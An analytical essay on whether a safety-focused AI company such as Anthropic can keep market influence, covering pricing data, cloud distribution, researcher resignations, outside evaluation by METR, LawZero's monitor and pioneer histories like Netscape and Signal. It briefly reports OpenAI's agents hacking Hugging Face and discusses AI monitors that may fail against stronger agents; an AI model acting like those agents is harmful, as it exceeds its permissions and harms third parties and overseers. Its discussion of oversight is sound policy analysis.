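*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models, and from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play mostly used much weaker ones. Openly available models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of the same measured ability, but never reached 30 percent of use on OpenRouter. Customers who chose closed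 models were therefore paying around ten times as much for something the benchmarks didn't measure, perhaps reliability or a style they preferred. Evans's description of models as nearly interchangeable doesn't seem true for developers, though it may be for casual chatbot users.

Mozilla's figures support the same conclusion. Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path*, written for the organisation, reports that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work and about 4 percent of the revenue. This is roughly what one would expect if open models cost a tenth as much as closed ones.

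This can protect a pioneer only so far. Demirer and colleagues found that most use was well below the frontier, and that for many purposes the best models didn't seem worth the extra money. If incumbents meet all of that demand with bundled products, pioneers keep the valuable work but lose the mass market. They could lose the valuable work too. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes the high prices that businesses pay as Anthropic's great strength, and as a possible weakness if those businesses push back on the cost.

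A pioneer can also lose its advantage in quality. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz attributes this largely to a period when its models were weaker than those of OpenAI and others. OpenAI doesn't own an office suite or a phone operating system, so at least in that quarter, a better model from another pioneer seems to have hurt Anthropic more than any company's bundled products did.

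### Customers who use several models

The first version of the example assumed that the customer would use only one assistant. Suppose instead that the two assistants are good at different things, so that having both is worth $45 a month. After paying $20 for the pioneer's assistant, the customer gains $25, which is more than the $20 gain from the bundled one alone, so they now buy the product they previously turned down. Using several competing suppliers at once, called multi-homing, means a pioneer can survive without displacing the default.

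Chan and colleagues think multi-homing makes it less likely that one company will take the whole market, and that defaults are too weak to lock people in when they can open any rival in another browser tab. Businesses have an extra reason to use more than one supplier. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, treats the filing as a lesson in the risks of relying on a single one.

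Firms' actual behavior is less encouraging for this argument. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of those firms still concentrated over 90 percent of their use on one model. They seem to have been trying out alternatives more than dividing work between models. The share also includes firms that use two models from the same supplier. A pioneer can probably get almost any firm to try its model, but a trial brings in very little money.

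Easy switching also makes it harder for a pioneer to impose safeguards, because customers who find them annoying can quickly leave. Evans recalls a history professor who defined power as the ability to make people do something they don't want to do, and doubts that OpenAI has it. Microsoft had it in the 1990s, when customers who disliked a change to Windows had almost nowhere else to go. Lock-in would let a pioneer be stricter, but it would also let a careless company neglect safety.

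### Incumbents that sell the pioneer's model

Incumbents often sell the pioneers' products as well as competing with them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell Claude through their clouds, and Anthropic in effect pays them for distribution. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts everything customers pay through those clouds as revenue, then records the clouds' share as a sales and marketing cost.

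The incumbents have reasons to keep renting out their distribution. In 2025 Stratechery named access to leading models as a risk for Microsoft and Amazon, since neither had a strong model of its own. It also judged Amazon's partnership with Anthropic more stable than Microsoft's with OpenAI. Its reasoning was that OpenAI was competing with Microsoft for customers through ChatGPT, while Anthropic sold little to consumers and could be content as a supplier.

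Teece would approve of this arrangement if the partner's asset were available from several competing sources and the invention were hard to copy. Anthropic meets the first condition fairly well, because it can bargain with three large cloud providers that compete with one another. It is doubtful that it meets the second. Teece warned that a partner may learn to imitate the invention and then compete from a better position than the inventor. Google already sells the same customers Claude, the computing power behind it, and Google's own model, Gemini.

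Being a supplier also changes the kind of influence a pioneer has. Anthropic still trains the model and builds its safeguards, which reach people it has never dealt with. But as Evans observes, people using a product built on an AI model usually don't know or care which model it is. These users won't ask other suppliers to match Anthropic's safety tests. Only the cloud or software company in between can do that, and it also sells several other models.

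A pioneer with enough money could buy distribution instead of renting it. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that after a stock-market listing, Anthropic could acquire a series of software companies, build Claude into their products and shut other models out. Teece advises inventors to own the critical assets when they can afford to, which for Anthropic would mean becoming an incumbent itself.

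## The case for influence from outside the frontier companies

Even if Anthropic keeps its customers and its place near the frontier, some people who care a great deal about AI safety would advise against relying on it. Three of them said so publicly between 8 September and 8 October 2026, and two had just left the company.

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. In his resignation post, which Revkin (2026) reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be careful. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic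 compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would lead it to do so. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he may not have seen much. He also left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of resigning for money.

About two weeks after leaving Anthropic's safety team, Joe Benton explained his decision in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He was about to join the independent evaluation group METR. In October, Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award in 2018, addressed the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work (Bengio, 2026).

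Bengio wants these researchers to quit, and would like some of them to join LawZero, his non-profit laboratory. Coxon asked them to "call for different conditions", which they could do without quitting. Benton directed his demands at the companies and gave his former colleagues no advice about their jobs. The three also disagree about what might work. Coxon is optimistic about American companies agreeing to slow down together, though he thinks preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. Benton would consider holding progress at today's pace a success. Bengio doubts that enough regulation will arrive in time and has more hope for a different kind of AI.

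### Competition and good intentions

Benton's main argument is that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, because falling behind costs too much. A company that tests a model for two extra months bears the whole cost in lost sales, while the lower chance of a catastrophe benefits everyone, including rivals who didn't wait. So even sincere founders will tend to test less than the public would want. Benton says this problem extends across companies. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic hadn't had an incident as severe.

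According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September, despite his incentive to say otherwise, that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

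Executives at both companies reply that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, since more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Nolan points out that the consequences can be worse when such models don't, and customers have little reason to pay to protect strangers from them.

But a company can spend too little on safety and still spend far more than its rivals. Benton's argument is therefore a good reason to want rules that bind every developer. By itself, it doesn't show that Anthropic should close or that its staff should leave.

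Benton and Bengio also disagree about how much choice the companies have. Benton describes safety researchers who feel their employers are trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Bengio told the United Nations in September that the race was "the product of choices" and that the companies could slow down, though nobody should count on it (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Benton's description seems right for a company acting alone, but Bengio seems right that the leading companies have a choice if they act together. Three or four of them could agree to slow down, although Benton notes that they would currently risk breaking antitrust law.

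### Rules that bind every developer

This helps only if someone outside the companies can do better. Bengio, Benton and Coxon think outsiders can change what companies do without selling a competing product, much as drug regulators set standards for medicines without selling them.

In his speech at the UN, Bengio proposed that governments license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. A developer would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and, later, safe to release. Because every developer would need a licence, a careful one wouldn't lose customers to a rival that skipped the tests. He would also require liability insurance. Insurers can charge more for poor safeguards, so carelessness would cost a company money before anything went wrong. Insurance should work better for ordinary accidents than for the worst cases, since nobody knows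 how to price a disaster that has never happened and no insurer could pay for human extinction.

Regulators also need to know what has gone wrong, so Bengio wants a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. In October he and fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in a letter calling for an international regulator and public disclosure of breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

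The companies hold most of this information, and they can lobby against the rules. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. The politics are difficult even without lobbying. On the day Coxon resigned, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" the following week, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The same report describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google starting work on a joint standards body. That body might spread good practices faster than a legislature could, but the companies would be writing their own standards.

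### METR and a frontier nobody can see

Benton doubts that governments will find the will to slow AI down while outsiders can't see what is happening. He writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. METR influences companies by examining them and telling other people what it finds. Legislators or customers who can't judge a model themselves can then check the company's claims against METR's. Benton also thinks it is important to show that independent checks are possible. Once METR has done one, a company can't easily argue that they are impractical.

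He wants companies to reveal how fast their models are improving and how close they are to AI that improves itself, and to report accidents and near-misses. He also wants their safety frameworks to meet a minimum standard, and outsiders to verify that the companies follow them. These frameworks are published policies on which dangerous capabilities the companies test for and what safeguards each one triggers.

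METR can't do much of this without the companies' help. The models Benton worries about most may be ones that a company uses internally and hasn't released, so testing the public product won't reveal them. To investigate an incident like the Hugging Face attack, as METR did in August, an evaluator needs records of what the agents did, staff who will answer questions, and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators could provide much of this, but only at Anthropic and only for as long as it chooses to keep the promise. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission also has a reason to soften its criticism. A legal right of access would solve that problem, but legislators may want evidence of danger before they grant one.

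### Public pressure

Coxon's post reached more than 90 million views in less than a day. Fortune's business editor observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, but that this one differed in its reach and in the political mood at the time. Many people in Washington shared the post as a sign that the government should act, according to TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. Coxon hopes to keep explaining to the public what the world may look like, as the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, does.

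Speaking out publicly is the quickest and easiest way to get attention, but attention doesn't settle what anyone should do, and it can fade within weeks. It also depends on people who know the companies from inside. Coxon was harder to dismiss because Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that this estimate is a personal guess about something that has never happened, but the public heard it because Coxon quit and Hubinger backed him while still working at the company.

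### LawZero and research without customers

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Today's models first learn to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people reward. Bengio thinks both stages give models goals that nobody intended. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an interview in which Bengio explained how he would instead train a model to estimate what is true.

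Bengio's method separates text that reports what somebody said from text that states an established fact, such as a measurement or a mathematical proof. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, the model should learn that these people hold a false belief, without becoming more confident that the Earth is flat. The finished model estimates the probability that a statement is true and how far to trust that estimate. It would first be used to monitor AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause harm, and the system would block the action if that chance is too high. Bengio hopes to later build agents from the same model by asking it which actions would achieve a goal safely.

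He says he can prove mathematically that such an AI, if trained under the right conditions, is extremely unlikely to do harm of its own accord. People could still misuse the AI. LawZero is training small models from scratch to compare with ordinary ones. It is also adapting models that other developers have released openly, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantee.

If the monitor works, regulators could require it or companies could copy it, and either would let LawZero change the industry without winning customers. But the companies would still have to install it around their own agents. Wiblin suggested that a leading company wouldn't want to put a fifth of its staff on an unproven method, but that one that was falling behind might. Bengio found this plausible. Critics also worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late.

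Money is another difficulty. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (about US$216 million) to LawZero (LawZero, 2026). Anthropic has roughly 600 times as much cash. LawZero also relies on industry for some of its computing power, including a donation from Nvidia in July. Bengio told Wiblin that a full frontier-scale model would cost billions, and in his October letter he mentions a plan to raise that much.

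That plan brings LawZero close to the strategy it is supposed to replace. OpenAI also began as a non-profit with founders worried about AI's risks. LawZero chose its non-profit form to protect itself from market and government pressure, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), though two governments now provide most of its funding. Building a small monitor would keep LawZero out of the race to build the biggest models, but a monitor much weaker than the agent it monitors might fail to predict what the agent is about to do.

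### Whether worried staff should leave

Bengio concedes that people inside the companies have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. He objects that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

The usual reply is that if an employee quits, others will build it anyway. The strength of this argument depends on the employee's job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so his departure may have slowed Anthropic very slightly and probably removed no safeguard. But a safety researcher who quits might have caught a dangerous flaw by staying. Bengio is appealing to the people who care most about safety, so he may be asking the wrong people to resign, unless he is right that their work mostly helps the company release models sooner.

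Bengio may also draw people from the wrong company. Coxon told TIME that people at Anthropic debated the risks openly, while OpenAI had many more employees who were there just for the money or hadn't thought about the stakes. If so, an appeal to conscience will take more people from Anthropic than from OpenAI. Bengio could answer that Anthropic is racing too and that slowing it down is good, but that wouldn't be worthwhile if OpenAI moved ahead.

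One problem with staying is that everyone can use the same excuse. Coxon found that many colleagues shared his fears but had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own work safe. Each could truthfully say that resigning alone would change little, even though a few hundred people resigning together might change a lot. They could also act together without resigning, as more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies did in July when they signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

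Amodei's own theory of influence partly supports Bengio. If rivals adopt safety practices because they fear losing staff, their researchers must be willing to quit, since a company can ignore researchers who never will. Benton's move to METR also avoids part of the usual objection. Anthropic lost a safety researcher, but he can now use what he learned there to examine both Anthropic and its competitors.

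A company changing an expensive plan because an outsider made it would be better evidence for working outside. For example, it might hold back a finished model after METR found a danger, or obey an audit law it had fought. A frontier developer putting LawZero's monitor around its agents would be even stronger evidence, since LawZero can't threaten to take the developer's customers.

The case for staying would be stronger if safety teams kept finding dangers that METR had missed, or if companies shut evaluators out after a critical report. It would also help to know whether companies have serious accidents more often after their safety researchers leave, though bad management could cause both the departures and the accidents. If METR got good access only at Anthropic, outside evaluation would still depend on having a sympathetic company at the frontier.

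## What happened to earlier technology pioneers

Single cases can support almost any forecast about Anthropic's influence. Netscape lost its early lead in web browsers to Microsoft, but Amazon sold books online before the big bookshops took the internet seriously and still leads online retailing. It therefore helps to begin with a count of outcomes across many industries.

In research on markets, a pioneer is the first firm to sell a new kind of product, regardless of its founders' beliefs. A safety-focused company such as Anthropic may not be a pioneer in this sense, and its prospects look quite different depending on whether it is.

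### How often pioneers last

Until the early 1990s, the evidence seemed to favour pioneers. *First to Market, First to Fail*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports the figures most people relied on. In PIMS, a large database of businesses, pioneers had an average market share of about 30 percent, compared with 19 percent for early followers and 13 percent for late entrants. More than 70 percent of market leaders were pioneers.

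The surveys behind these figures reached only firms that were still in business, so pioneers that had gone bankrupt didn't lower the average. They also relied on one employee at each firm to say whether it had been a pioneer. In PIMS, 52 percent of firms called themselves pioneers, including competitors in the same market. An employee who joined decades later may believe that a successful firm was first because everyone has forgotten the firm it replaced.

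Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, avoided both problems by reading what people had written when each product was new. They used 450 articles and 125 books to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from sewing machines to personal computers. To show why old sources matter, they quote a 1960s magazine that called Howard Johnson's, the pioneer of restaurant franchising, the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains". Most people today would think that described McDonald's.

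They could identify the pioneer in 36 of the categories; the others, such as soap and flour, are too old. They compared these pioneers with the early leaders, the firms with the largest market share while the product was first growing. They counted a firm as failed if it stopped selling the product under its original brand name.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
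| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |
| Failed, in categories that began after the Second World War | 44% | 6% |
| Still led, in categories that began after the Second World War | 6% | 44% |

On average, early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer, although in the post-war categories the gap was only five years.

Much of the difference between these results and those of the older surveys comes from counting failed firms. These firms have no market share, so excluding them raises the pioneers' average share from 10 to 19 percent, about halfway to the 30 percent in the surveys.

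Golder and Tellis also picked categories that should have made pioneers look more successful. They took 12 from a list of brands that had stayed near the top for sixty years, and chose another seven because each had a famous pioneer. Yet only four of the 36 pioneers still led, and Golder and Tellis thought being first clearly explained the lead of just one, Crisco vegetable shortening. Coca-Cola also still led, but its original recipe contained cocaine, which probably helped bring customers back.

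Golder and Tellis's comparison of pioneers with early leaders isn't a fair test of whether a company should let somebody else go first, a strategy they suggest considering. A firm has to be winning already to count as an early leader, while pioneers are counted whether or not they succeeded. A company that waits may become the early leader or one of the many latecomers that never led anything, and Golder and Tellis give no failure rate for those latecomers. They attribute the early leaders' success to committing large resources to building the market, but many firms that went bankrupt did the same.

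### Where one market ends and another begins

The count also depends on how a researcher defines markets. Golder and Tellis treat 3M, which began selling its Thermofax copier in 1950, as the pioneer of copying machines, and Xerox, which arrived in 1959, as a latecomer that took over the market. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a 2012 handbook chapter, Lieberman and Montgomery object that this definition of the market is too broad and that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying. If they are right, Xerox's success counts as a pioneer's rather than a latecomer's.

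Golder and Tellis anticipated this objection. If researchers can define markets as narrowly as they like, they can call every leader a pioneer, and no evidence could count against the benefits of being first. Golder and Tellis also found that pioneers did no better in the narrower categories they studied, such as light beer and diet cola. Their answer is a good reason not to redraw markets after seeing who won, but it doesn't settle whether Xerox was a pioneer, since office managers in 1960 may well have thought of a plain-paper copier as a different product.

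Lieberman and Montgomery's survey of later research is more favorable to pioneers, finding that they often keep a larger share of the market, at least for a while. Among money market funds, an investment product that almost any finance company can copy, the first to enter averaged 29 percent of the market, the second 19 percent and the third 6 percent. The evidence on profits is less encouraging, with one study in the survey finding that pioneers earned more than their followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that. Studies of pioneers' survival have conflicting results.

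They argue that being first helps a company only if it uses its head start to get something rivals will struggle to match: technology they can't copy, scarce resources, customers who would find it hard to switch, or a product that becomes more useful as more people use it. AI pioneers look rather weak on most of these. Rivals copy their features within months, and many customers can change models easily. The pioneers' strongest advantage is probably a scarce resource, the few hundred people who know how to train the most capable models, though those people can resign.

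### When the technology keeps improving

*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* (2002) compares 36 product categories by how much later entrants gained from newer technology, which could make their products both better and cheaper. Where that gain was large, pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often. They also did worse where buyers cared a lot about quality, and better where buyers cared about variety. This makes sense, because a pioneer with an unusual flavour can keep the customers who like it, but nearly everyone will switch from a slow computer to a fast one.

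AI looks like a bad market for pioneers. Models improve greatly from one generation to the next, and most people want the more capable one, at least for difficult work. Competitors also arrive quickly. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average time before a competitor entered fell from about 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Google released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

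However, new technology mainly hurts a pioneer that is stuck with the old technology, such as a manufacturer with a factory full of machines for an obsolete process. An AI company replaces its main product several times a year, and it can use the latest training methods as soon as anyone else if it can pay for the computing power. Rapid progress is therefore most dangerous to an AI pioneer that runs short of money.

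Samsung's memory chip business shows how a company can stay ahead under these conditions. Samsung didn't invent the chips, but once it had caught up technically, it was regularly the first to sell each new generation. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, it had little competition at the start of each generation, so it could charge high prices, and it spent the profits on being first again. Samsung led the market from the early 1990s until early 2025, when SK Hynix passed it, largely by selling more of the memory that AI chips need.

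A frontier AI company could do something similar by charging a premium while its model is the best and spending the proceeds on the next one. But its lead may last only weeks or months, which leaves little time to earn the premium. Samsung also needed a lot of outside money to catch up in the first place, and it could get that money because it was part of a huge industrial group.

Amazon is a better example of a start-up that kept its lead. Lieberman and Montgomery attribute its success to heavy investment in technology, infrastructure and partnerships after it opened in the 1990s, which let it expand from books into types of retailing where it hadn't been first. It built its own complementary assets before the established shops could make full use of theirs, and had better warehouses than they did by the time they took online sales seriously.

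In *Schumpeterian competition and diseconomies of scope*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson use the histories of IBM and Microsoft to examine why dominant firms often do much worse when a new technological era begins. A dominant firm can share resources between its old and new businesses, or set up a small firm inside itself that behaves like a start-up, but this often goes badly. Google's slow start with chatbots, after its own researchers had invented the transformer, fits this pattern, but its later recovery does not.

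### Netscape and Internet Explorer

Netscape released its Navigator browser in December 1994, and Chan and colleagues write that three-quarters of internet users had adopted it within four months. In a memo that the US Department of Justice later quoted in its antitrust case against Microsoft, Bill Gates worried that Netscape had 70 percent of browser use, "allowing them to determine which network extensions will catch on". Gates attributed this influence to market share, and it is close to the kind that Anthropic wants over AI safety.

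The judge in that case, Thomas Penfield Jackson, described what happened next in his November 1999 findings (US Department of Justice, 2006).

| | Navigator | Internet Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| All use, January 1996 | Over 80% | About 5% |
| All use, November 1997 | 55% | 36% |
| All use, late summer 1998 | About 50% | About 50% |
| New users, second half of 1997 | 39% | 57% |

Microsoft paid particular attention to new users because the internet was growing so quickly that they would soon outnumber existing users. If half of all users have a certain browser but only 30 percent of new users choose it, its share falls to about 37 percent by the time the number of users has tripled, even if nobody switches. Its share keeps moving towards 30 percent as more people arrive. In late 1997, Navigator still had a comfortable lead in total use, but more new users were already choosing Microsoft's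 browser.

Internet Explorer had also become much better. Jackson found that by late 1996 the average user couldn't tell much difference between the two browsers, and he thought Microsoft would probably have failed without this improvement. But he didn't think quality explained the size of the shift in market share. Internet Explorer's share was already climbing fast months before Microsoft released version 4, the first to beat Navigator in a significant number of product reviews. In early 1998 an internal Microsoft presentation concluded that many customers saw "no strong reason to switch".

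Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choice*, used data on browser use to show that distribution with new computers had more effect than technical improvements on both which brand people chose and whether they moved to a newer version. When Bresnahan presented this research at a conference in 2004, he described people as "rationally ignorant" about browsers because they mostly used whichever one came with their computer, according to the Chicago Fed's *The Economics of Standards* (2004).

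*Information Acquisition and Consumer Choice*, an unfinished draft by Bresnahan, Landvoigt and Yin (2011), asks why defaults have so much power. Downloading a different browser took effort in the 1990s, but people might also have known about the alternatives and thought them much the same, or never have looked. The draft concludes that not looking mattered far more than the other two reasons, although it covers people who kept an old version of a browser, not the choice between Netscape and Microsoft.

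Netscape lost out to Microsoft even though its browser was famous. In his findings, which are on the US Department of Justice website, Jackson noted that the public saw Navigator as nearly synonymous with the web, and that Microsoft's executives worried a free browser of similar quality wouldn't be enough to overcome that association. Fame may not protect ChatGPT either, although defaults should work less well against it if they depend on people not knowing the alternatives, because hundreds of millions of people have already tried it.

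Besides bundling Internet Explorer with Windows, Microsoft stopped computer makers from removing the obvious ways to open it, limited how prominently they could feature Navigator, and persuaded AOL, then a leading internet provider, to accept restrictive terms. Jackson concluded that without such measures Internet Explorer wouldn't have overtaken Navigator in three years. Netscape's defeat is therefore strong evidence that an incumbent can beat a pioneer by combining bundling with exclusion, but weaker evidence that bundling alone is enough. AI pioneers should face a milder version of Netscape's problem if today's incumbents avoid the restrictions that got Microsoft sued.

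The law was too slow to help Netscape, which agreed to sell itself to AOL in November 1998, a year before Jackson published his findings. Microsoft later lost its lead to Google's Chrome, which overtook Internet Explorer in about 2012. As Axios' *AI race's winner might not yet be born* (2025) points out, Google didn't exist in 1996 or 1997, when Microsoft and Netscape were fighting.

### Slack and Teams

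Slack, a workplace messaging service, opened to the public in 2014. Microsoft launched a competitor, Teams, in 2017 and included it in the Office subscriptions that businesses already had. In July 2019 Microsoft announced that Teams had 13 million daily users, while Slack's latest figure was about 10 million. By April 2020, with much of the world working from home, Teams had 75 million.

Slack complained to the European Commission in July 2020 and agreed that December to sell itself to the software company Salesforce for $27.7 billion. The Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2023, three years after the complaint, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission accepts commitments in respect of Microsoft Teams*. In June 2024 it told Microsoft its preliminary view that the company had been abusing its dominant position since at least April 2019 by tying Teams to its other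 applications, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on commitments offered by Microsoft over possible anticompetitive practices*.

The case ended in September 2025 with a settlement. The European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns* lists Microsoft's promises, which include selling its office suites without Teams at a lower price and letting customers with long-term licences switch to those versions. Euronews (2025) reports that most of the promises bind Microsoft for seven years, while those on data portability and on working with rival products last ten. Microsoft paid no fine, but the Commission could impose one of up to 10 percent of the company's worldwide annual revenue if Microsoft breaks its promises. Microsoft extended the new prices to the rest of the world from November 2025, as it announced in *Evolving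 our productivity offerings*.

By then Teams had about 300 million monthly users, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft Teams dispute resolved five years after Slack complaint*. In ITPro's *Salesforce says Microsoft's anticompetitive tying of Teams harmed business*, the president of Salesforce welcomed the settlement but complained of "many years of lost competition". The settlement came five years after Slack's complaint, longer than ChatGPT has existed. An AI company that lost its customers to a bundled product would probably go bankrupt or be acquired before a remedy arrived.

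Bundling was probably only one reason for Teams' success. Teams also handled video meetings, which businesses suddenly needed in 2020, and many IT departments like to buy everything from one supplier. Nobody seems to have separated these causes in Slack's case as carefully as Bresnahan and Yin did for browsers.

Slack would count as a success in Golder and Tellis's figures, since Salesforce still sells it under its own name. Its shareholders also did very well. But a safety-focused company that survived by being acquired could lose the power to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, because the buyer would make that decision.

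### What Netscape left behind

Most people who use the web today have never opened Netscape's browser, Navigator, but they depend on security technology that the company introduced in 1995. That technology, SSL, encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, so that a customer can send a card number without a stranger reading it on the way. Microsoft proposed a competing method. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, then developed a common standard from Netscape's version and published it in 1999 as TLS. Tim Dierks, who edited the standard, later recalled that the name was changed partly to avoid the appearance of simply approving Netscape's work.

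JavaScript, the programming language that runs inside web pages, has a similar history. Brendan Eich wrote the first version at Netscape in ten days in May 1995. Microsoft built its own copy into Internet Explorer the following year, and Netscape took the language to another standards body, Ecma, which published a common specification in 1997. Nearly every website now uses JavaScript.

Both spread because a browser had to work with websites that already existed. When Microsoft copied JavaScript, most people used Navigator and programmers were writing pages for it, so a browser that couldn't run those pages would have seemed broken. Netscape had its large share just as the web was settling on its basic methods. Bresnahan and Yin (2009), in *Standard setting in markets*, explain that Navigator itself had looked likely to become the standard browser until rapid growth in demand and Microsoft's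 distribution changed the outcome. Replacing JavaScript would have been much harder than replacing Navigator, because users could switch browsers on their own but couldn't rewrite the websites that relied on JavaScript.

Few AI safety practices have this advantage. A company that doesn't test its model for help with biological weapons can still sell it to Anthropic's customers, and their software will run just as well. A safety practice would be harder to drop if other people's systems depended on it. For example, banks might only accept instructions from AI agents that carried a standard proof of who had authorised them. A pioneer that wants lasting influence would benefit from looking for such practices while its market share is still large.

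### Mozilla's shrinking power to refuse

Netscape made its browser's code public in 1998 and started the Mozilla project to develop it. The non-profit Mozilla Foundation later took over, with a mission to keep the internet open to everyone. Its Firefox browser came out in 2004 and reached roughly 30 percent of browser use by about 2010, but now has only a few percent. Mozilla is perhaps the closest thing the web has had to a safety-focused pioneer, because it competed for users partly to change how other companies behaved.

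This worked for a while. While Microsoft neglected Internet Explorer, Firefox gave programmers a reason to follow common standards instead of writing for a single browser. In 2004 Mozilla, Apple and the browser company Opera started the group that developed HTML5, a new version of the language for writing web pages.

Mozilla kept contributing to web technology as Firefox's market share fell. Its engineers found a way to run demanding programs such as games at close to full speed inside a browser, and by 2017 Google, Apple and Microsoft had all adopted WebAssembly, the successor to that method. Mozilla also helped found Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections that are useful regardless of how many people use Firefox.

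Mozilla found it much harder to refuse features. It opposed building copy protection for films into browsers because that meant running code users couldn't inspect. But Google, Microsoft and Apple supported it, and film companies insisted on it. In May 2014 Mozilla gave in, explaining that people would otherwise have to use another browser to watch protected films. Mozilla might have forced the film companies to compromise if it had held most of the market, but it had a shrinking minority, so refusing would have lost it users without changing anything.

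Other companies also copied one of Mozilla's ideas, but it had little effect. In 2011 Firefox added a setting called Do Not Track, which sent websites a request not to track the user across the internet. All the major browsers soon had it. But websites were free to ignore the request, and most did, so Mozilla removed the setting in early 2025. Counting the competitors that copied Mozilla would therefore have greatly overstated the setting's success.

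A safety-focused AI company might lose influence in the same uneven way. With a small market share, it could still publish a better method of testing models, and others might adopt it because it was useful. But its refusal to sell a dangerous capability would matter less and less, since customers could get the capability elsewhere. Much of what Anthropic hopes to achieve involves persuading others to hold something back, and Mozilla's influence of that kind faded first.

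Mozilla also became dependent on a competitor. Most of its income comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox.

### Signal's encryption inside WhatsApp

Signal did far better than Mozilla at getting an incumbent to adopt the central part of its mission. Its developers, a small group led by Moxie Marlinspike, wanted private messaging for everyone. They designed an end-to-end encryption method, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, and published the design and code. In November 2014, a few months after Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp, they announced that they were working with WhatsApp's engineers to build the method into its app. By April 2016, the encryption protected the messages of more than a billion WhatsApp users by default. Signal's own app had a tiny fraction of that many users.

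Several things made this unusually easy. WhatsApp's founders already believed in privacy, and one of them, Brian Acton, later gave $50 million to start the Signal Foundation. The encryption didn't make the app noticeably slower or harder to use. WhatsApp made very little money at the time and didn't depend on reading messages to sell advertisements. It would have been much harder to persuade WhatsApp to adopt a precaution that annoyed users or reduced revenue.

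WhatsApp also left out some of Signal's privacy protections. Signal tries to keep almost no information about its users, while WhatsApp can still record who contacts whom and when. Until 2021, WhatsApp backups on Google's and Apple's servers lacked end-to-end encryption. But WhatsApp fully adopted Signal's main protection, the end-to-end encryption of messages sent between phones.

Signal's history supports working from outside at least as much as staying at the front. Its developers had strong technical skills and a working product, but they didn't have or need a large market share. Bengio's LawZero hopes to do something similar with its monitor for AI agents. However, people remember Signal because it succeeded. Specialists admired PGP, the email encryption program Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, but most people never used it. Judging small projects by Signal alone would repeat the mistake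 of the surveys that left out pioneers that had failed.

### When incumbents adopt part of the mission

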